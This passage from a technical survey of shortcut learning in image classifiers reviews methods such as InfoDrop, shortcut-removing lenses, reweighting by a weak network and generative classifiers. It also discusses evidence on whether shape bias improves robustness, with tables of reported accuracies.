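*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests arrangement more directly. In each trial, a network processes an original picture and two scrambled versions that keep its local patterns but not its layout. The trial counts as correct if the network's final representation of the original is the most different of the three, so guessing would score 33%.

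Using Top-K to keep only the strongest 20% of responses raised the scores of two versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. One version, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of images before it was trained as a classifier, rose from 69.8% to 94.6%. The other had trained only as a classifier, and it rose from 62.1% to 88.1%.

The scrambling test only requires a network to represent an original picture differently from two scrambled ones, whereas the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues require it to name the animal. This difference may reconcile the gains above with the anagram results, in which a similar filter raised shape bias but barely improved the score for arrangement.

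The scrambled pictures may also differ from the original in ways unrelated to layout. Li and colleagues made them by adjusting random noise until its internal statistics in a VGG network resembled those of the original. They ran 10 rounds instead of 100 to save time, so both scrambled versions could share leftover noise or other artefacts that make the original stand out. Such simple differences could explain why some parts of the early layers in ordinary vision transformers scored almost 100%, but attention in those layers can also combine distant patches, so they may have detected layout.

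The anagrams are the stronger evidence on whether sparsity helps a classifier use global structure, and they suggest that it doesn't help much. An observation by Li and colleagues supports this. As they trained an image generator with the Top-K filter, the responses the filter kept formed connected regions that corresponded to parts of objects. A filter that picks out parts can reduce reliance on texture, but the network still has to learn how the parts fit together.

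### Making the background matter less

In *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, Shu (2025) trains a network to be less sensitive to regions that contribute little to its prediction, without removing any part of the image. The method finds these regions from the network itself, so it needs no labels showing where the object is.

For image $x$, let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The method calculates

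$$R(x) = \nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert p(x) \rVert^2,$$

which measures how changing each pixel would make the prediction more or less decisive. With two classes, the quantity being differentiated is 0.25 when the network gives each class a probability of 50%, and 0.41 when it gives them 90% and 10%. Pixels with a large value in $R$ are those to which the network's confidence is most sensitive.

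The method averages these values over the colour channels and smooths them over windows 31 pixels wide to make a soft mask. Regions of high sensitivity count as foreground and the rest as background. The method then adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One penalises variation in $R$ across the background, and the other encourages images with similar foregrounds to have similar patterns of sensitivity. After training, the developer discards the mask, and the network runs as before.

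Despite its name, the method doesn't limit the number of bits in a representation. Shu derives a bound that links the background penalty to a noisy version of mutual information, but says the method differs from the classical information bottleneck. The method also doesn't limit local features, so a patch of fur or feathers in the foreground can still determine the prediction.

The mask also depends on what the network has already learned. Suppose a classifier distinguishes tortoises from sea turtles by the sand or water around them. Its confidence will be most sensitive to the sand and water, so the mask will treat them as foreground and the penalty may fall on the animal. The method could then strengthen the shortcut. It is more likely to help when the network already relies mainly on the object.

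Shu's experiments don't test either case, because they measure clean accuracy and heatmap quality rather than accuracy under distribution shift or reliance on shape. They cover five datasets and four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer). On three datasets of birds, pets and dogs, heatmaps from the trained ResNet-50s overlapped slightly better with the boxes people had drawn around the animals. Revealing pixels in the order given by the heatmaps also raised the networks' confidence faster in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. Removing the most important pixels first should make confidence fall quickly, but it fell more slowly than before in 9 of the 12.

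A control with random masks suggests some of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right region. For a ResNet-50 on bird photographs, the score for revealing pixels rose from 48.5 to 59.2 with the proper mask and to 51.7 with a random one. With the extra calculations, training took about 2.4 times as long and used twice the memory. A test on Waterbirds, where the background is a known shortcut, would show whether the mask selects the bird or the habitat.

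## What if the shortcut is not a texture?

Many shortcuts are not textures. For example, a hospital's token appears once in the corner of a scan, and a camera's compression setting changes pixels across the whole picture too slightly for anyone to notice. A filter that removes repetitive patterns may leave such cues in place, or even make the classifier rely on them more by removing competing evidence.

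### A mark that stands out from its surroundings

Shi and colleagues' InfoDrop filter drops a unit more often when its input patch resembles the patches nearby. If one letter of a watermark replaces a patch of outline in the earlier cat picture, the letter resembles none of its 48 neighbours, so its similarity sum is about 1, compared with 30.1 for a patch of fur. Its self-information is therefore 4.9 bits higher than the fur's. At a temperature of 1 and with 100 draws, InfoDrop sets a fur unit to zero 67% of the time and the letter's unit about 4% of the time.

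During training, the later layers would receive the letter in nearly every picture but only about a third of the fur. If the watermark is correlated with the label, the filter keeps the shortcut and removes evidence about the cat. This prediction comes from the formula, not from an experiment. The filter would remove more of a watermark that repeats at short intervals, because each letter would have look-alikes nearby.

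The patch penalty should in principle do better, since its side classifier can use any information in a patch to predict the label. But the penalty averages the side classifier's loss over all locations, and AlexNet's first layer has 3,025 of them. A mark that fills one location barely changes the average, however well it predicts the label.

### Editing the shortcut out of the image

A more direct remedy is to erase the mark. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to do this without telling it what to erase. In self-supervised learning, a network is first trained on a task that needs no human labels, such as determining which way up a photograph is. Developers hope the network will learn about objects in the process, but a logo or a line of text also shows which way is up and is easier to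 use.

The second network, called a lens, turns each image into a slightly altered copy, and the main network has to solve the task from the copy. The lens $L$ learns to make the main network fail by minimising

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - L(x_i) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the main network's loss and $\lambda$ is the price of changing the image. A high price leaves room only for small edits that do a lot of damage. A watermark 20 pixels square covers 400 of the 50,176 pixels in a standard picture, so erasing it costs about a sixtieth as much as changing half the picture by the same amount per pixel.

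Minderer and colleagues tested the lens on CIFAR-10 photographs to which they had added either a small arrow in the corner or a slight shift between the colour channels, which imitates the fringes a camera lens can produce. After training the main network on the rotation task, they froze it and trained a simple classifier to name the objects from its features. The lens raised accuracy from 17.8% to 76.8% when the cue was the arrow, and from 19.3% to 73.5% when it was the colour shift. A network trained on photographs with neither cue reached 81.8%. The lens therefore removed a diffuse cue almost as well as a local one.

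On ImageNet with no shortcut added, the lens improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points across four self-supervised tasks. The researchers tried five values of $\lambda$ for each task and reported the best, so these gains are slightly overstated.

The lens targets whatever features make the task easy, even if they are reliable. In photographs of dogs, it altered the eyes and nose first, and changed the legs only when the penalty for changing the image was lower. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that such features may be useful later, so they combine the features computed with and without the lens. That is sensible when the later task is unknown, but if a classifier has a known shortcut, combining the features would restore it.

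Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary labelled training. One part of their lens produces a mask $A$ with values between 0 and 1 that marks where to edit, and another part produces replacement content $R$. The edited image is

$$I' = A \cdot R + (1 - A)\cdot I.$$

The penalty depends on the mask's average, and the lens can edit a fraction $\rho$ of the image without being penalised. The classifier also trains on unedited copies of the images. Without them, the classifier stopped using the shortcut once the lens had erased it, the lens then stopped erasing the shortcut, and the cycle began again.

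The researchers trained classifiers on images with planted shortcuts and tested them on images without any. Three runs of each gave these average accuracies:

| Images | Planted shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour of a dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Position of a dot | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Goose or pelican | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
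| Goose or pelican | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Goose or pelican | Text across the picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recoloured the dot when its colour was the shortcut, and painted over it with an estimate of the background when its position was the shortcut. It did much worse when the shortcut was text stretching across the picture, and accuracy stayed closer to chance than to the 78.9% of a network without the shortcut.

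When the shortcut was the position of a dot, the best $\rho$ was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that the dot covered. Much larger values let the lens damage the rest of the image. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how large the shortcut is, or to have a set of images without it for tuning $\rho$. Müller and colleagues had no such set for their chest X-rays, so they compared heatmaps. The ordinary network focused mostly on text in the corners, and the one with the lens focused more on the lungs. The heatmaps don't show whether the lens improved the diagnoses.

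The method assumes that shortcuts are small and core features are spread more widely. If the core feature were a small tumour, the lens could learn to remove it.

Erasing a cue can also lower accuracy on images where the cue points to the correct class. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared erasing cues with correcting for them inside the network. The cues were backgrounds and accompanying objects. They paired each image with a copy that lacked the cue, then replaced the features at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. In the early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In most images, it stopped working at some depth, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

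They then trained a module to choose a layer before that point and rebuild the features there as if the cue were absent. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8%, while accuracy on images with the usual background fell only from 98.1% to 97.2%. Erasing the background from the input instead gave 85.7% worst-group accuracy and 93.0% on images with the usual background. Wang and Lu attribute the difference to influence that builds up inside the network, but a cue that has been fully removed from the input has no influence to build up. It seems more likely that the editing was imperfect or that the edited pictures looked unfamiliar to the network. Both approaches need a mask that shows where the cue is.

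### Letting a weak network find the easy images

A developer who doesn't know where the shortcut is can look for suspiciously easy images. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very simple network does well on a hard problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, with two kinds of shortcut. One was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The other was a faint mask of random noise, with a different fixed mask for each class. In each experiment, 30% of the training images in both classes carried the shortcut.

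The noise is better described as diffuse than as global, the term Dagaev and colleagues use. Each small patch contains a fixed piece of the mask, so it carries some evidence about the class without relating distant parts of the image. The noise isn't a repeating texture either. It makes neighbouring patches slightly less alike, so InfoDrop would, if anything, be less likely to drop them.

Their method first trains a small network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. The convolution has no nonlinearity, so the network can compute only weighted sums of pixel values. That is enough to detect a line or a noise mask that always occupies the same pixels. Each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ then gets the weight

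$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct class. The weights are divided by their total in each batch, and a large network trains on the weighted images.

As an invented example, suppose 30% of the images have the shortcut, and the small network is 99% confident about those and 70% confident about the others. The weights are 0.01 and 0.3, so the images with the shortcut get 1.4% of the total weight instead of 30%. Learning the red line then does little to reduce the large network's loss. But if every training image had the line, every weight would be 0.01, and dividing by the total would give each image the same share as before. The method therefore needs enough images without the shortcut.

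Dagaev and colleagues measured the effect by giving each test image the shortcut of the opposite class. An ordinary ResNet-56 did badly on these images and very well on images with the usual shortcut. After weighted training, accuracy was similarly high on both, and on images with no shortcut. They show these results in a bar chart without exact figures, and describe the loss of clean accuracy as small. The pattern was the same for both shortcuts and for a VGG-11.

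The weights have to come from a weak network. Using only the weights, a simple classifier could detect which images had the red or blue line with 91.5% accuracy when the weights came from the small network, but 70.0% when they came from a ResNet-56. Always answering "no line" would also score 70%, because 70% of the images had no line. The ResNet-56 had learned nearly all its training images, so its confidence didn't distinguish the ones with shortcuts. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the large network's weights often suppressed the most typical examples of a class.

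Comparing the two networks' accuracy can also warn of a shortcut. When Dagaev and colleagues repainted photographs in 200 classes so that each class had its own style, the small network's accuracy was 70.1% and a larger one's was 88.0%. On the original photographs, the small network's accuracy was only 8.5%. But a simple rule can be correct. Forest and sea may really be easy to tell apart in satellite images, and the method would then give less weight to the best examples. Dagaev and colleagues found that the method helped less on pairs that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. They also offer no general way to choose the size of the small network.

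### Shape can be a shortcut too

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, from low ones that carry the coarse layout to high ones that carry detail. In a 2023 paper, *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for classes that a network recognises from only a few of these frequencies. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and ranked the frequencies by how much the network's loss rose. Then they filtered every test image to keep only the top 5% of frequencies for that class.

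If the network still recognises the class, those frequencies are enough for it to do so. If it also assigns the class to filtered images of other things, it is probably responding to the frequencies and not to the object. The table shows results for two ResNet-18s trained on ten ImageNet classes. One was trained on ordinary photographs, and the other was also trained on photographs repainted to weaken texture as a cue. A hit is a filtered image of the class that the network labels correctly, and a false alarm is a filtered image of something else that it assigns to the class.

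| Class | Ordinary: hits | Ordinary: false alarms | Repainted: hits | Repainted: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 80% | 12% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Container ship | 54% | 19% | 6% | 6% |
| Siamese cat | 80% | 4% | 98% | 55% |

Repainting largely removed the network's dependence on a few frequencies for zebras and container ships, which the researchers attribute to texture. But it also made the network depend on frequencies that carry shape for Siamese cats. The network now classified more than half of the filtered pictures of other things as Siamese cats. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 92.0% and 91.6%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change in shortcuts.

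These results show what the network relies on, but not whether the cue fails elsewhere. To test this, Wang and colleagues collected art, cartoons, toys and other renditions of related classes. The network trained with repainted photographs labelled about half of the tabby cats as Siamese cats, which counted as correct. The ordinary network did so for 27%. Wang and colleagues warn that such a gain can be illusory, because the test images happen to contain the same shape cue.

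Their test for zebras is less convincing, because a classifier that correctly identified both zebras and horses would fail it. To pass, a network had to call a horse a zebra. The ordinary network did so for 2 of 70 horses and the other for none. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks had missed the animal's shape, but stripes do distinguish zebras from horses.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on all of ImageNet. Most of these shortcuts matched texture patterns. They helped the models on altered test sets that kept the texture but hurt them on renditions, so whether they counted as shortcuts depended on the distribution shift.

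### Traces of the camera and the file

Some cues are invisible to people. JPEG compression, which simplifies an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, leaves slight patterns in the pixels, as do sharpening, resizing and the camera itself. These patterns can predict a label because people photograph different things in different ways. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that web images with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

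To test whether such links cause networks to use the traces, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned each class a setting and varied the share of its images that received that setting instead of a random one. As the link grew stronger, a ResNet-50's features contained more information about the compression, and also about resizing and the make of camera. With strong links, accuracy fell on ordinary photographs but rose on test images with the same link between class and setting, which is good evidence that the traces had become a shortcut.

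Networks trained on the original ImageNet also retain traces. Stojnić and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could identify each trace from a ResNet-50's features. They compared ordinary training with two remedies. One altered the training images with blur, colour shifts and greyscale conversion. The other added a linear layer after training to keep a side classifier from identifying the JPEG setting.

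| Measure | Random guess | Ordinary | Altered images | Added layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% |
| Resizing identified | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% |
| Camera maker identified | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Effect of JPEG setting on accuracy | – | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Clean accuracy | – | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

The fourth row compares two cases. In the first, the reference images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and those of other classes had a different one. In the second, the other classes had the test image's setting and the correct class did not. A network unaffected by compression would score the same in both. Neither remedy removed the traces completely, but each cut the gap between the two scores by roughly half or more and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.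 The added layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also made the resizing and the camera harder to identify.

Altering the training images raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on a broader set of renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. The paper links these gains to the reduced traces, but greyscale images and colour shifts also teach a network to classify without colour, which sketches lack, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The added layer is a cleaner test because it targets only compression. It improved accuracy under distribution shift for many pre-trained networks, mainly those most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

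The same traces can be core features in another task. The networks trained on images whose JPEG setting was strongly linked to their class were better at telling generated images from photographs.

### Modelling the whole image

The methods so far try to find a cue and remove it or reduce its influence. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead train a network to account for everything in the image. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, how probable the image is for each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

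$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\ p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

For images, they used a diffusion model that takes the class as an input. To classify an image, they add random noise $\epsilon$ to it, tell the model that it shows class $y$, and measure how well the model predicts the noise. With $x_t$ for the noisy image and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the model's prediction, the score

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2\big]$$

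stands in for $\log p(x \mid y)$. They repeat this for several samples of noise and every class, and choose the class with the smallest error. That takes many passes through a network of 395 million parameters for a single image, and Li and colleagues call the cost impractically high.

They trained every network from scratch and chose settings by clean accuracy alone, without using knowledge of the shift. In the table, shifted accuracy is measured on the worst group for Waterbirds and CelebA, on a new hospital for the tissue slides, and on the worst region in later years for the satellite images.

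| Dataset | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: shifted | Generative: clean | Generative: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier also beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts, although on CelebA its lead over the best of them was only half a point. Model size doesn't seem to explain the result on Waterbirds, because larger ResNets did no better there than a ResNet-50. Pre-training might narrow the gap, since the best pre-trained transformer that Ghosal and colleagues tested did even better on the worst group.

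Li and colleagues attribute the generative classifier's advantage to its training signal. A shortcut can cause gradient starvation in an ordinary classifier, meaning that once the shortcut gives the right labels, little gradient is left for learning other features. A generative classifier must still learn to predict the rest of the image. In a test on online comments, the gradients from examples where the shortcut worked soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

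A classifier that learns the core feature may still not rely on it. In the tortoise example, even a perfect generative model of the training data would classify by the background whenever the cues disagree, because the background predicts the label correctly more often.

A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues compared a linear generative classifier with an ordinary linear one on artificial data where a shortcut was right 90% of the time. When the core feature was almost never wrong, the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight, even after only 16 examples. When the core feature was noisier, and alone would be right about 95% of the time, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both clean and shifted data. Body shape in the tortoise example is less reliable than that, since it is right only 90% of the time.

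Adding a generative model to an ordinary classifier doesn't bring the same benefit either. In Yang and colleagues' Chroma-VAE, the first classifier still relied on the blue square, even though the network also learned to reconstruct whole portraits. Li and colleagues found a similar limit with online comments, where training one network both to model the text and to predict the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for predicting the label alone. Using the generative model to choose the label raised worst-group accuracy to 61.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

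## Does less reliance on texture make classifiers more robust?

Many remedies for shortcuts are based on the assumption that relying less on texture makes a network more robust to changes in images. Most of the early evidence came from networks trained on photographs with altered textures. These networks were more robust in many tests, but their training images were also more varied than ordinary photographs, and variety alone can make a network more robust.

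### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues, who devised the cue-conflict test, rendered every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original labels. A cat might now have the brushwork of a seascape, so texture was little help in predicting the class, but most outlines survived.

BagNets, which classify images by adding up evidence from small patches, were trained to check that local patterns were no longer enough. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on ordinary photographs and 79.0% on repainted ones. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches still scored 48.9% on the repainted photographs, so small parts of objects remained informative.

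A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs had a much higher shape bias than an ordinary one. It also did better on pictures with added noise, altered contrast and several other distortions it had not been trained on, but not on blurred pictures. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 artificial corruptions such as noise, fog and JPEG compression, training on both repainted and original photographs reduced a standard error score from 76.7 to 69.3.

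Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains in robustness to greater reliance on shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Their experiment can't confirm this explanation, because repainting the training images makes texture uninformative and also exposes the network to a much wider range of appearances, and either change could improve robustness.

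### Separating shape from variety

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects. They turned photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into edge maps, black and white drawings of the outlines. Edge maps contain no colour or surface texture, so they should teach a network about shape without showing it a variety of styles. They also repainted the edge maps, and blended the repainted versions with the original photographs in equal parts.

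Every ResNet-18 in the comparison except the ordinary one trained first on altered images, then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. All had a clean accuracy of about 87%. The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures, the resulting shape bias, and their average accuracy on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corrupted images |
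|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues compare networks by how many shape answers they give. By that measure, a network trained on edge maps learned more about shape than one trained on repainted photographs, yet it was less robust than a network trained in the ordinary way. The usual formula ranks the network trained on repainted photographs higher for shape, because that network almost never named the texture. The comparison between these two networks is therefore weak evidence on its own against the original claim.

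Two other comparisons don't depend on the choice of measure. Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias without improving accuracy on corrupted images. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, although it gave fewer shape answers and had a lower shape bias than any other network trained on altered images. The test has only 100 pictures, but a larger experiment with 200 classes gave similar results. Accuracy on corrupted images was 35.8% after ordinary training and 52.4% after training on repainted photographs. Training on edge maps and then repainted photographs produced the most shape answers, but accuracy was lower, at 47.7%.

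The researchers conclude that repainting photographs works because it varies their appearance while keeping them fairly close to real ones, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Consistent with this, repainting photographs in the style of other photographs from the same collection worked nearly as well as using the style of paintings.

The edge-map experiment shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust. Noise adds false edges and blur weakens real ones, so depending on thin outlines may make a network fragile. A network that used the arrangement of larger parts instead might be more robust.

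Mummadi and colleagues also froze the filters of an ordinary network and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal responses. Retraining these on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred images from 43% to 77%. Retraining them on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Because the network was retrained on the kind of image used in each test, these results don't measure robustness to unfamiliar changes. They do suggest that ordinary training produces features for shape and for corrupted images but gives them little weight.

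### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Some were trained on repainted or otherwise altered photographs, some on adversarial examples, and others with contrastive learning or newer training recipes. Earlier studies had often compared networks with different designs, which can affect both shape bias and robustness. Many of the links those studies reported between the two disappeared when the design stayed the same.

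The researchers measured shape bias, reliance on coarse or fine detail, and the range of detail in which noise disrupts recognition. None of these predicted performance across all their tests, which covered clean photographs, corruptions, sketches and other renditions, and adversarial attacks. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on clean photographs, with no significant exceptions. On a set of unaltered photographs that mislead classifiers, only strongly texture-biased networks showed significant improvements. But the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, did 10.4% worse on them than the best network, whose shape bias was 17%.

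Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest, so a study of only one group could find a relationship that doesn't hold in the other. This observational comparison can't show the effect of changing shape bias alone, because each training method also changes many other things.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports a trade-off among networks trained on altered images. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on pictures in unfamiliar styles but fell on a group of noise tests. The paper advises against raising shape bias to make networks robust.

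A network can also have a high shape bias without being trained on altered textures to increase it. Li and colleagues, in their paper on keeping only the strongest responses, mention a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters whose shape bias is close to that of people. This network differs from a ResNet-50 in much more than shape bias, so its performance under distribution shift can't establish whether shape bias makes classifiers more robust.

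### Different corruptions damage different cues

In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained two ResNet-50s on the same 128 classes. For the shape-biased network, they replaced each training photograph, half the time, with an edge map or a map of self-information, the quantity InfoDrop uses to find texture. For the texture-biased network, they used shuffled patches instead. The table shows accuracy on six of the 15 corruptions and the average across all 15.

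| Corruption | Shape-biased | Texture-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Frost | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| Fog | 54.6% | 43.6% |
| Glass blur | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6% | 41.3% |

The texture-biased network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the image. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these corruptions change shape more than texture. InfoDrop similarly did better on noise and worse on blur, and blur was also the weakness of the network trained on repainted photographs. The advantage on noise runs against the trend in *Clarifying Myths*, so the effect of shape bias on robustness to noise seems to depend on how a network acquired that bias.

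A second comparison used one network trained on photographs with altered colours and another trained on shifted, slanted or rotated photographs. The first network scored higher on images with reduced contrast (68.9% against 45.1%), and the second scored higher on images with motion blur (66.9% against 50.9%). These differences may not be due to shape and texture alone, because altering colours directly prepares a network for changes in contrast, and rotating a digital image usually blurs it slightly. Qiu and colleagues similarly note that, for their first pair of networks, the corruptions that favour the texture-biased network produce images closer to its training images.

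The best cue also varied with the class. The researchers trained further networks entirely on shape images or entirely on shuffled patches, and tested each on images of the same kind. For 64 classes of animal, accuracy was 69% with shape and 74% with patches. For 64 classes of artefact, such as cups and chairs, it was 71% with shape and 62% with patches. When the images were corrupted, patches still did better for animals (28% against 25%) and shape for artefacts (34% against 19%). Shuffled patches can preserve colour and small parts such as an eye, so the result for animals shows an advantage for local features in general, not just texture. A method that suppresses local features may therefore remove some of the best evidence for identifying animals, even in corrupted images.

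### Random convolutions

Repainting changes the photograph, unlike the patch penalty, which changes how a network learns from it. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed a less resource-intensive way of changing the photograph, which needs no paintings or style-transfer network.

Their method passes each training image $I$ through a single convolution with random weights $\Theta$ before the classifier receives it. The method first picks a kernel width $k$ of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, then draws every weight from a bell curve:

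$$I' = I * \Theta, \qquad \Theta \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{1}{3k^2}\Big).$$

The output is another three-colour picture. Each of its values is a weighted sum of $3k^2$ input values, because the kernel covers $k^2$ positions in three colours. Dividing the variance by $3k^2$ keeps the output on roughly the same scale as the input.

With a kernel one pixel wide, the convolution only changes the colours. Wider kernels also change fine patterns. Two neighbouring patches of lawn look alike, so they usually still look alike after the same random weights are applied. A patch of the cow usually comes out looking different from the lawn, so the cow's outline stays visible. Structures smaller than the kernel may be lost. Since the weights change throughout training, the classifier can't rely on any one colour or texture.

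One version of the method leaves half the images unchanged. Another blends every original with its altered copy in random proportions. For ImageNet, both also make three versions of each photograph and penalise the network for making different predictions for them.

The table compares these methods with the patch penalty on ImageNet-Sketch. All the networks are AlexNets trained on ImageNet photographs.

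| Method | Ordinary network | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Patch penalty | 12.04% | 13.06% |
| Random convolutions, half unchanged | 10.28% | 18.09% |
| Random convolutions, blended | 10.28% | 16.91% |
| Repainted photographs | – | 17.62% |

The starting points differ because the patch-penalty network and the network for repainted photographs both started from an already trained AlexNet, while Xu and colleagues trained their AlexNets from scratch, both with and without random convolutions. The difference between 18.09% and 13.06% therefore understates the advantage of random convolutions, which improved on their baseline by 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the patch penalty.

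Random convolutions raised shape bias from 25% to 48% when half the images stayed unchanged, and to 55% with blending. The blended version was still less accurate on sketches, so shape bias doesn't explain which version worked better. The starting figure of 25% is also far below the 43% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for AlexNet, which shows that networks with the same design can differ widely in shape bias.

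Xu and colleagues also repeated the patch-penalty experiment on PACS. With the original code, average accuracy was 70.2% without the penalty and 71.1% with it. In their own implementation, the penalty raised accuracy only from 66.6% to 66.7%, while random convolutions reached 70.5%. So differences in training probably explain much of the original paper's gain of more than four points.

The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much colour matters for sketches. Ordinary training scored 55.3% on the sketches in PACS. Accuracy rose to 60.1% with training on grey images, 62.4% with random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and 69.7% with random convolutions. Changing colours produced up to half the gain from random convolutions, although the ordinary result varied a lot between runs. Adding the penalty for inconsistent predictions raised accuracy on sketches to 72.0%, but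 lowered it on photographs from 86.6% to 81.8%.

Changing the training images may work better than the patch penalty because it affects every layer, while the penalty acts only on single patches in an early layer. Any part of the network that depends on the original texture produces errors once the texture changes, and training can correct them. These results come from an old network and a few tests, with the clearest advantage on sketches, so they don't show that altering the images is always better.

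### Texture without the object

Another approach trains the network with examples of what it should ignore. Contrastive learning usually makes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network, without labels, to represent them alike and to represent other photographs differently. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) added a picture that keeps the photograph's local patterns but not its object, and trained the network to represent this picture differently from the photograph too.

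Let $z$ and $z_+$ be the representations of the two copies, $z_t$ that of the texture picture, and $z_n$ those of other photographs. The loss for one photograph is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z\cdot z_+/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_+/\tau} + e^{\alpha z\cdot z_t/\tau} + \sum_n e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between degrees of similarity and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new penalty. To lower the loss, the network needs features that the two copies share but the texture picture lacks. Fur colour alone won't do, since all three pictures contain it.

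The researchers made these pictures in two ways. One method used an algorithm to extend two patches of the photograph into a full picture of texture. The other tiled a new picture with patches 16 to 72 pixels wide, taken from random places in the photograph. The table shows results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Added pictures | Clean | Corrupted | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
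| None | 77.88% | 43.08% | 28.24% | 32.92% |
| Texture, $\alpha = 2$ | 77.76% | 43.58% | 29.11% | 33.36% |
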